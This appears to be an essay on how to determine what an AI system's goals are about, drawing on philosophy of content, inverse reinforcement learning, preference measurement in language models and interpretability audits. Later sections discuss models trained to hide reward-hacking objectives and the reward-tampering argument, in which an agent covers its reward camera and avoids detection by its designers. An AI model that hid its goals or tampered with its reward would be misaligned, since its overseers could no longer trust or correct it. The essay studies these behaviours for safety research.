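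We can do the same with the paperclip machine. Suppose a company that sells stock photographs buys it because it is good at producing pictures of paperclips. Taping up the photograph would have been a malfunction in the factory, but it is what the new owners want. The machine does it in both places, so an interpretationist who cares about alignment should identify the machine's goal by what predicts its behavior rather than by the purpose it serves.

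Some AI systems are also hard to begin interpreting. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that Davidson's method involves finding the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of how a speaker gets from perceptions to actions. A system with no senses and no body might have neither. They suggest that its data inputs and outputs could play these roles, which seems reasonable for a machine that controls a factory but is harder to apply to one that only prints a number.

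### What the reward system rewards

Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connect desire with reward-based learning. On Schroeder's view, wanting something for its own sake means, roughly, having a reward system that treats representations of it as rewards, so that they shape what one learns. The content of the desire is the content of those representations.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, describes the neuroscience that makes this kind of view attractive. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that a standard learning algorithm closely matches the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals. The algorithm compares an old estimate of future reward with a newer one and uses the difference to correct the old one. Haas illustrates it with a weather forecaster who predicts on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, then lowers this to 60% on Tuesday. The forecaster can conclude before Saturday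 that Monday's figure was too high, and give a lower one the next time a Monday looks similar. Reward also lets us separate final values from instrumental ones, because only some outcomes are rewarding in themselves.

The rule gives high rewards for images, which suggests that the paperclip machine wants images if the rule belongs to the machine's own reward system. But it isn't clear that it does. Haas notes that in machine learning, researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. Nobody gives animals rewards in this way, so their brains must somehow turn the taste of an apple into a reward. If we treat the designers' rule as part of the machine, the machine wants whatever the rule rewards, and by definition training could never produce any other goal. If we leave the rule out, the machine may have no reward system at all. Yet the machine will still steer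 towards something, even if the designers switch off the training algorithm before they put it to use.

Even when a reward system is plainly the creature's own, the theory depends on a separate account of what the creature's mental states are about. If a part of the frog's brain treats a certain visual state as a reward, we still have to ask whether that state is about flies or small dark moving things. Haas also mentions a proposal that people reward themselves for progress towards goals they have set, such as getting married. To know what such a person wants, we need to know what their idea of marriage is about, and we can't learn that from the reward system.

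New desires are also a problem for any theory that relies on past reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, although nobody has ever rewarded him for doing that. A defender of such a theory can reply that John's concepts got their content from simpler beliefs and desires, and that he can combine those concepts in new ways. This is plausible, but the details are still missing. If it is right, an AI system that combines concepts freely could also develop goals that nobody ever rewarded.

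### Contents without a human equivalent

The candidates so far have all been things we can name, but Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's states might have contents that no human language can express. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Investigators feed a system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data, and it identifies a crucial factor. As examples of this factor, it lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a new disease, which we could name, or a cause that cuts across our categories so thoroughly that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

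They then consider a version of Isaac Asimov's rule that no robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a system has no concept of harm or injury, we can't give it exactly that rule, because it can only follow rules made up of concepts it has. It might follow something close to our rule in every case we tested and still treat an unfamiliar kind of injury as harmless.

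Cappelen and Dever don't think this makes the rule hopeless. We could look for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to harm, by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine its content and whether it plays the role for the system that "harm" plays for us. They call this matching "bridging". People do something similar when they treat "ouch", which expresses pain without describing anything, as though the speaker had said "I am in pain".

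Another option is to learn the system's concept ourselves. But we would learn very little by introducing a word, "gloobish", for whatever feature makes the system's red light flash. We could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, without understanding any Greek. A system that defined "harm" as "whatever people call harm" would understand harm just as little.

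Cappelen and Dever argue that a proposed source of content has to explain how the content could serve its usual purposes, such as making sense of a system's actions or changes of mind. This is their reply to the worry that allowing alien content lets us attribute anything to anything. They illustrate the worry with a man who claims that his pet rock says it is snowing, because for rocks, meaning depends on where the quartz crystals are. His theory fails the requirement because the crystals' positions don't explain how such a meaning could serve those purposes. A goal with unfamiliar content would meet it if the goal let us predict what the system did next.

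None of these cases shows that an existing system has such contents, but the possibility means we have to consider more candidates. The paperclip machine's goal might be about a category that includes paperclips, certain springs and a few kinds of photograph, grouped by some regularity we have never noticed. We would probably call this category "paperclips" as long as the machine stayed in the factory.

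### Whether language models' states are about anything

Asking what a language model's goals are about assumes that its states are about something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that large language models meet important conditions of causal, informational, structural and selection-based theories of representation. They rely partly on research that finds information about the world in the models' internal activity. They are less sure that the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, and consider the evidence inconclusive.

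In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière respond to the common objection that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things the text describes. They argue that a state can be about the world if its function is to carry information about the world. In their view, training on human preferences can supply this function because it adjusts the model to meet standards that concern the world, such as getting facts right. They don't think a system needs a body or a camera for this.

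That answer depends on a theory of function, so it faces the same difficulty in saying what training selects for. People who rate a model's answers reward the ones that seem accurate to them. Unless a rater makes a mistake, rewarding accuracy and rewarding apparent accuracy would produce the same ratings. And even if one of the model's internal states is about Paris, the model may have no goal involving Paris. Work on representation can show that a model has the representations a goal would need without showing that it has the goal.

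Cappelen and Dever also warn against assuming that a system's words have their ordinary meaning. They discuss GPT-3, an early language model, which learned from website text collected by an archive called Common Crawl. When GPT-3 printed "snow is white", ordinary English conventions might have determined what this meant, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that the archive's way of extracting and storing text might have determined it instead, perhaps in a way we couldn't fully understand. The example is deliberately far-fetched, and conventions seem a much better guess for text that people read and rely on. Still, it means that a model's statement "I want to help" is not enough to establish what its goal is about.

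### Is there always a fact to find?

Neander, Millikan, Fodor and Papineau each offer a theory meant to pick out one content. Dennett denies that there is always one to pick out. Bennett thinks that Quine's thesis about translation has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, although Dennett's denial has sometimes seemed to depend on it. One can accept that the nature of some thoughts makes them indeterminate without taking a view on translation in general.

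Bergman goes further than tolerating indeterminacy and argues that it is a real feature of some states. His main evidence is the case of the frog, where theorists disagree about both which theory is correct and which answer a correct theory should give. Some want the content to explain the frog's behaviour, which favours "food", while others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small dark moving thing". Bergman sees no neutral way to choose between these demands and thinks the best explanation is that the frog's state has several contents at once.

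The frog's state has only a limited range of candidate contents, and nobody thinks that it represents distant helicopters. Bergman contrasts this with a problem that Saul Kripke raised, in which a speaker's past use of a word fits endlessly many rules for using it in future. If nothing ruled any of them out, there would be no such thing as meaning. In 2021 Bergman compared the frog's case to the vagueness of "bald", which has borderline cases but clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) concludes that this kind of indeterminacy and vagueness are probably different phenomena, though it still defends indeterminacy.

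The later paper describes a state's several contents as a "mosaic" of norms. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct in one respect, since something small and dark is moving past, and incorrect in another, since there is no insect. The contents complement each other because an insect can also be a speck, and Bergman argues that together they give a fuller picture than any single content would.

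That is less reassuring for goals, which Bergman says he has not considered. A belief can be partly right without causing any trouble, but a machine with wire on one side and tape on the other has to act. If its goal is about both paperclips and images, taping up the photograph fulfils the goal in one respect and not in the other, so we still can't tell what the machine will do. Bergman also has to exclude strange candidates such as "an insect before a certain date and a pellet afterwards", and he does so by appealing to natural resemblances. This works well for frogs. But although "paperclips during testing and images afterwards" looks just as strange, it might not be so unnatural for a system that can tell whether its designers are testing it.

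The argument from disagreement is also weaker for machines. Philosophers who disagree about the frog have no agreed standard for choosing between their answers. For alignment, a fairly clear standard is whether the goal attributed to a system predicts what it will do in the cases that matter. Two engineers who disagree about the paperclip machine can give it some tape and watch what it does, so their disagreement might only show that nobody has run the experiment.

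Bergman expects indeterminacy to shrink as states interact more with one another. Suppose a frog learns to ignore pellets because it hears the pop of an air gun before they arrive. If its state were only about small dark moving things, we would have to say that the frog had *mislearned* something, since it now fails to register some of them. It makes more sense to say that the state was about flies or food all along and that the frog got better at recognising them. He thinks that human beliefs may be fully determinate for this reason, because they draw on many kinds of evidence and guide many kinds of action. Capable machines might be too. But he calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic", and a machine that learns to recognise images more reliably is improving in the same sense.

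Designers who can't say what a system's goal is about therefore need to know whether there is a hidden fact to discover. If there is, where they should look depends on what makes it a fact. On a theory based on selection, they should study the training records and the reward rule. On a theory based on interpretation, they should observe how the system behaves when the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Only observing behavior is sure to bear on what the system will do, because two machines with identical records can behave differently.

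If a machine's goal is indeterminate, its designers have no precise content to discover and can only make the goal more definite. They may not know whether it is indeterminate until they have run some tests. A machine that chooses wire in every test probably has a fairly definite goal in that respect. If its choices vary with the lighting or the day of the week, it may have an indeterminate goal or two definite goals that conflict. Either would be a reason to change the machine before giving it more to do.

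### Are human desires any more definite?

Someone might object that this asks too much of machines, since human desires are often indefinite and people get along well enough. A person who wants a successful career may never have considered whether they want the work, the salary or other people's admiration. The three usually come together, and if the person could have only one, they might not know which to choose. Perhaps there would be no fact about which of them they had wanted before. People don't conclude from this indefiniteness that the person is a danger to their colleagues.

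Bergman would say the comparison is unfair to people, since most theorists think human beliefs and desires have determinate content. But his argument is about beliefs, not desires. It seems safer to accept that human desires are sometimes indefinite and ask why this does so little harm.

Human desires are about one thing rather than another partly because people share a biology. Hungry people seek food rather than photographs of food without being taught to. When a person hasn't settled exactly what they want, they usually settle it in a way that others recognise, because similar things hurt, tire and please people. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more optimistic about interpreting lions, because lions are like us in many relevant ways. Pets are even more like us, since they share some of our social life as well as much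 of our physiology. AI systems lack our appetites and fears, but people built them to draw distinctions that people care about, such as whether a tumour is malignant.

People also share a language, and can use it to settle what they want as they go along. An employee who isn't sure whether the boss wants a report done quickly or thoroughly can ask, and the boss may only then decide. Today's AI systems can ask too, and they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This should help, but less so if the system's words don't mean what ours do.

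Finally, most people can't do much on their own to get what they want. Someone who turns out to want admiration rather than good work may be a disappointing colleague, but others can notice, complain or stop cooperating, and the damage is usually small. The same indefiniteness has often been much more dangerous in an absolute ruler, even though rulers share our biology and speak our languages. Fewer of these safeguards would apply to a machine that can do far more than any person and lacks a human body and upbringing.

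## What behaviour and internal states reveal about a system's goal

Suppose an inspector comes to the factory after the designers have left and has to find out the paperclip machine's goal. The inspector can watch the machine work and can also examine its internal states. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how much an observer can learn from watching alone.

### Working backwards from behaviour

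Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the inverse method in 2000. The resulting function is a guess about the agent's goal, so we could use the method even on a human driver, who never received a reward signal.

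In the simplest version, we assume that the agent always does whatever earns it the most reward in the long run. We then look for reward functions under which no other behaviour would have earned more than the behaviour we saw. A reward of zero for everything always passes this test, because every course of action then earns the same total. It fits a machine that makes paperclips, one that melts them down and one that sits idle.

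An algorithm therefore needs another rule for choosing among the functions that fit. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the rule in the first papers on the subject was to pick the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero function, but it is the observer's own assumption, and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

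Reward functions that are far from zero can also fit the same behaviour while looking very different from each other. Imagine an agent in a corridor of three squares that gets a reward of 1 for entering the third, where the walk ends. We can build a new reward function from the old one with this formula:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for moving from square s to square s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount γ (gamma), here 0.9. The potential Φ (phi) is a number we can choose freely for each square, except that it must be 0 where the walk ends. Let the potentials of the three squares be 0, 5 and 0.

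| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First square to second | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second square to third | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

Walking straight through is worth as much as before, even though the new rewards make it look as if the agent wants to reach the second square and avoid the third. Under the original function, the reward of 1 comes one step late, so the walk is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the new one, it is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9.

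Going to the second square and staying there has a total value of zero under either function. The move there now earns 4.5, but each step spent waiting there earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and over an endless wait these penalties, after discounting, add up to −4.5. This method, called potential shaping, works because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only the potential of the starting square remains, so the total for every possible walk from that square changes by the same amount.

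*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which of these ambiguities matter. A reward function is only partially identifiable if several versions of it would remain possible even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, the paper determines which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. The ambiguity does no harm if we would reach the same answer to our question using any of the remaining versions.

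Potential shaping and multiplying every reward by the same positive number are both harmless in this sense, because neither changes which behaviour is best in any environment. If two candidate goals for the paperclip machine differed only in these ways, the inspector could ignore the difference, even with tape in the factory.

A more dangerous ambiguity arises because an action can have several outcomes, and the agent's choices depend only on their average reward. Suppose a machine's wire turns into a paperclip half the time and a useless tangle the other half. One machine gets a reward of 1 for a paperclip and 0 for a tangle, and another gets the reverse. Feeding in the wire has an average reward of 0.5 for both, so they make the same choices however long we watch. If the factory then buys better wire, which turns into a paperclip nine times out of ten, the average reward rises to 0.9 for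 the first machine and falls to 0.1 for the second, so the second may well choose a different action.

Rewards for things that can't happen are even less constrained. Before the machine could use tape, it couldn't produce an image of 10,000 paperclips without the paperclips, so its behaviour was compatible with any reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, a reward function can give that action any average reward and still fit the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires that rewards depend on what an action leads to, as well as on the action and the situation in which the agent takes it. That assumption seems right for goals, which are mostly about outcomes.

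More data from the same factory won't remove this ambiguity, and other kinds of data often don't help either, because most leave similar ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, which for the inspector means changing the wire and leaving tape around.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the agent has always done what was best for its goal. People often don't, and their errors follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. To learn what such people want, we have to work out their reward function and their planner at the same time. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases.

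Many combinations of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour. A sensible explanation of the paperclip machine might be that it wants paperclips and sometimes fumbles the wire. These explanations fit equally well:

- The machine has no preferences at all, and its planner would produce this behaviour whatever it wanted.
- At every moment, the machine wants to do precisely what it is doing, and it does so perfectly.
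- At every moment, the machine wants to avoid what it is doing, and it always picks the action it likes least.

Scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, the three absurd explanations are very simple, because they contain almost nothing beyond the information that any explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to separate preference from error in every situation, which takes more information.

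Every explanation of a system's behaviour also has an opposite that fits. If "wants paperclips and pursues them with these errors" fits, so does "wants as few paperclips as possible and gets everything backwards". The two are about equally simple, because they differ only by a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the absurd and mirror-image explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. They support this by noting that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. Even without the conjecture, the mirror-image explanation means we can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent is trying to make paperclips or failing to avoid making them.

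Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and this still doesn't settle its goal, so observing it in new environments doesn't help. A complete list of a machine's behaviour is enough to predict it only as long as nobody changes the machine. Suppose two machines make paperclips, one because that is its goal and the other because it plans badly when trying to avoid making them. If their designers correct the planning errors and leave the goals alone, the first machine will make more paperclips and the second will stop.

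The result also matters to anyone who builds a second system to pursue whatever goal the first one seems to have. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with a case of this, in which AI systems learn what people want by observing them. Their solution is to make assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

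In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that part of having beliefs and desires is probably acting in ways you believe will get you what you want. If so, a machine that always acted against its supposed goals wouldn't have those goals. This rules out the strangest explanations of a system's behaviour, but it helps much less with ordinary errors. For example, someone who buys overpriced chocolate may have a bias or may just love chocolate.

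### What language models choose

Language models suit this kind of inference because researchers can give them the same choice thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

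They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility of an outcome x varies around an average μx with variance σx², and the chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = F((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. For example, if the averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. Some inconsistency is useful because a model that often switches between two outcomes must value them almost equally. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for learning rewards from comparisons: choices with the right kind of noise reveal both the order of the options and how far apart they are, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order.

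The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. The largest models had a less than 1% chance of showing a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also tended to rate a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to, as one would expect if they valued the situation as a means to those outcomes. This tendency disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

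Some of the preferences were disturbing. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predict 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the newer models' preferences are consistent too.

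The evidence on stability is more mixed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, swapping their order and relabelling them from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". A choice that flips under such changes reflects the form of the question rather than a preference. Relabelling usually made little difference, though it mattered more over some time horizons. Changing the framing of the question shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

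The order in which options are presented seems to affect a model's choice mainly when the model has little reason to prefer either one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses options that differ in expected return and risk. When one option was better on both counts, the models chose it in all 1,260 comparisons, regardless of its position. Position decided more comparisons as the options became closer in value. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will choose one even when it has no preference, and a researcher who asks only once may mistake that choice for a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore compares forced choices with a version that also allows "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

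A model's setting can also change what it seems to value. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collects more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The ranking of 50 very different outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but values in more subjective categories changed a great deal. So did exchange rates, the kind of figure illustrated by GPT-4o's ten lives for one. It is therefore hard to treat an exchange rate as a fact about the model apart from the setting in which it was measured.

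*LLMs Contain Multitudes* concludes that a model has a separate stance for each context rather than a fixed system of preferences. That may be right, but a model with one stable goal, such as giving whatever answer suits its assigned role, could make the same choices. Its answers about countries would change with the role. Fitting utilities to the answers wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers in every context tested.

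It is also unclear whether these preferences are about outcomes. When a model prefers the sentence about the parrot, its choice does not bring about what the sentence describes. It might favour that outcome, or it might favour the sentence as something a pleasant assistant would choose. Chalmers considers it a tricky question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent the world. Favouring the outcome and favouring the sentence lead to different behaviour only when a model has to take an action that has consequences.

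Results from less artificial tests are weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed from a long list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. For now, the fitted utilities are good evidence about how models will answer similar questions and much weaker evidence about what they would work to bring about.

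### Reading a goal from the inside

An inspector may prefer to examine a machine's internal state rather than rely on its behaviour. Petersen warns that this state doesn't typically settle what the machine's values are about. His claim deserves a closer look for artificial networks, because we can record their complete internal state, which nobody can do with a frog or a person.

Chalmers wants researchers to be able to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To produce such a log, researchers would have to do more than find the concepts that are active in a network. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.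 A system that represents an earthquake could believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

Existing methods make some progress towards identifying a system's goal. Some researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers, to read facts from a network's internal activity. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activity so that a black piece became a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represented the piece.

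Probes are much harder to use for goals. To train the Othello probe, the researchers needed many positions labelled with the right answer, which they could easily provide because they could see the board. A probe for goals would need examples labelled with the network's actual goals, and if we could label those reliably, we wouldn't need the probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns, without labels, to describe another network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study that found millions of such features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Another was active when the model flattered people. As Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having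 a concept of sycophancy, so this feature may reflect a trait rather than a goal of flattering people.

He finds no clear evidence in the published work that these features separate goals from other attitudes. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often mentions goals. But research has found that the stated reasons are often not the actual reasons for the answer.

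A thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's, which Chalmers retells, also supports Petersen's claim. On Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O but a different substance that looks the same. A person here and their double there can be in the same internal state, yet one is thinking about water and the other about that substance. If Putnam is right, examining the internal state alone couldn't show which liquid the person is thinking about. Chalmers accepts this but thinks that thoughts also have a narrower content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. Both people share this narrower content, which is something like "the clear liquid around here".

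The narrower content is probably enough to predict a machine's behaviour. A copy of the paperclip machine connected to a perfect simulation may have a goal about simulated paperclips, but it will respond to the same inputs in the same way as the original in the factory.

Engineers can also use a machine's state without interpreting it, by running a copy in a simulation that includes tape and watching what it does. A complete record of the state therefore contains the information about how the machine would treat tape, even though nobody can read it off directly. Petersen's claim seems right about interpreting a state but too pessimistic about how useful the state is. The test still requires the engineers to think of including tape, and the simulation must be good enough that the copy behaves as it would in the factory.

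### Auditing models with planted goals

Researchers have begun to test whether investigators can discover a goal without knowing what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

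Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of making a chat model write the user's messages. The model learns to keep its secret when it writes the assistant's replies, so it may reveal things in the user's messages that it would otherwise hide. The kind of access investigators have can matter a lot. In another 2025 exercise, investigators who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

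Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 56 models to examine. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained further not to confess to it. The investigator could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

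With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, with no chat format. Tools that examined internal activity did less well overall, and they made results slightly worse on average for the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. One tool, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

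Internal evidence did help in particular cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the models that were easiest to audit, the investigator found this through conversation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because the investigator saw features about regulation and asked about it. Two tools that used no internal evidence reached 15.

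The failures are more relevant to questions of content. One model had learned to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was flattering its users. In both cases the investigator had relevant evidence and still failed to describe the behaviour correctly.

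Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), these oracles beat earlier interpretability methods at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them, and did at least as well as the best conversation-based methods on two of three tasks. One danger is that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and base its answer on that. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which the nearby text never contains the secret word. All four oracles tested were right more often than the one time in twenty expected from guessing.

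According to the same paper, the case with no list of candidates is the hardest, and it is the most important for auditing because an auditor doesn't know the hidden objective in advance. The best an auditor can do in that case is check the oracle's most confident answers first. This helps somewhat, since a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two-thirds of the time or more.

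A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes a piece of a model's internal activity in words and another that tries to rebuild the activity from the description. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers at Anthropic used this method while training Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

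It doesn't follow that the model wanted to please a grader. A student can notice that an exercise looks like an exam question without caring about the mark. The training method also favours any description from which the second part can rebuild the activity. If "paperclips" and "pictures of paperclips" worked equally well, training would not favour the correct one.

### Correlation, cause and content

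The inspector of the paperclip machine might find a feature that is active whenever the bin is full. This alone is only a correlation, and the machine may not use the feature for anything. Mazeika and colleagues found the same kind of evidence inside language models. They trained probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and for larger models the probes predicted the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The network therefore contains information about the utilities, but this doesn't show that the information produces the choices.

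The inspector can test whether the feature has any effect by changing it. If suppressing it makes the machine stop fetching wire, the feature helps to cause the behaviour. This is stronger evidence that the feature represents the machine's goal, but many parts of a machine affect what it does without representing its goal. For example, suppressing a feature that represents the wire's position would also stop the machine from fetching it. Pushing a feature far beyond its usual range may also produce behaviour the machine would never otherwise show, like the false confessions in *AuditBench*.

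Even a feature that drives a system's pursuit of a goal might be about either paperclips or images of paperclips. This is because, in a factory without tape, the feature carries information about both and helps to produce both.

In experiments with planted goals, researchers know what goal they gave the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers looked for features that were more active when a model was pursuing its objective than when it wasn't, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the comparison relied on knowing when the objective was at work, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't know.

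But the researchers only know what they trained the models to do, just as the designers of the paperclip machine only knew what they had rewarded. Text that strongly activated the dessert feature included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes". This text is consistent with a goal of promoting the brand, a goal of promoting mousse in general, or just a habit of writing like a dessert advertisement. Similarly, the models in *AuditBench* with a bias towards Russia might want Russia to do well or might only have learned to phrase things in its favour, and an investigator who reported the bias would succeed either way.

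To tell such candidates apart, an inspector has to create a situation in which they differ, and internal access then becomes much more useful. When the paperclip machine detects that it is looking at a photograph, the inspector can observe the feature that drives its work as well as its behaviour. If the feature still responds as it does to a full bin, it is probably about images, and if it stops responding, it is probably about paperclips. With copies of the machine, the inspector could test thousands of variations in an afternoon, including combinations of sights, sounds and weights that would never occur together in the factory.

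## What a reward signal tells the system that receives it

A machine in training may have to infer what its designers want from rewards alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the machine can't tell from rewards whether its designers cared about something in the world or only about the sending of the reward.

### The box and the camera

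"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" gives an example that sets aside the difficulty of measuring how well things are going. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent isn't told how this setup works, so it has to find out by acting and seeing what reward follows.

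Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience. The reward could be the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or the number that the camera sees (the proximal hypothesis). If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent can get more reward only by improving the world, as the designers hoped, but if the proximal one is true, it can also get more by changing what the camera sees.

Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the distal hypothesis is nine times as likely as the proximal one. After each observation, it should update these odds by Bayes' rule:

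new odds = old odds × P(observation | distal) / P(observation | proximal)

With nothing between the camera and the box, both hypotheses predict the same reward. The fraction is 1, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million rewards. Better measurement wouldn't change this, because the box is already perfect.

Now suppose the box shows 0.3, and the agent could hold a card marked "1" in front of the camera.

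| Action | Reward if distal (90% likely) | Reward if proximal (10% likely) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the camera alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hold up the card | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 |

If the distal hypothesis is true, covering the display doesn't lower the reward, which is still whatever the box shows. So the card is worth trying even though the agent thinks it probably won't work. The expected gain is the probability of the proximal hypothesis times the gap between the box's number and 1, here 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so it is largest when the world is going badly and the box's number is low.

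When the agent tries the card, it receives a reward of 1. The distal hypothesis predicted 0.3, so the agent lowers that hypothesis's probability to zero, or nearly zero if it allows for occasional misreadings. It then expects 1 with the card and 0.3 without it, and has no reason to put the card down. The agent isn't confused, because the number really does reach it through the camera.

The designers might respond by watching for the card and sending a 0 whenever they see it. The agent would then learn that a card brings a 0 if the designers notice it. But this also fits a slightly different proximal hypothesis, that the reward is whatever number finally gets sent. Under that hypothesis, the agent does best with a card that nobody notices. No observation can refute a hypothesis of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never tell the message from what the message refers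 to.

This is worse for the designers than the frog's case, where the evidence fit flies and small dark moving things equally well. The agent can run an experiment to find out which hypothesis is right, and the result counts against the one its designers wanted it to believe.

### What the argument assumes

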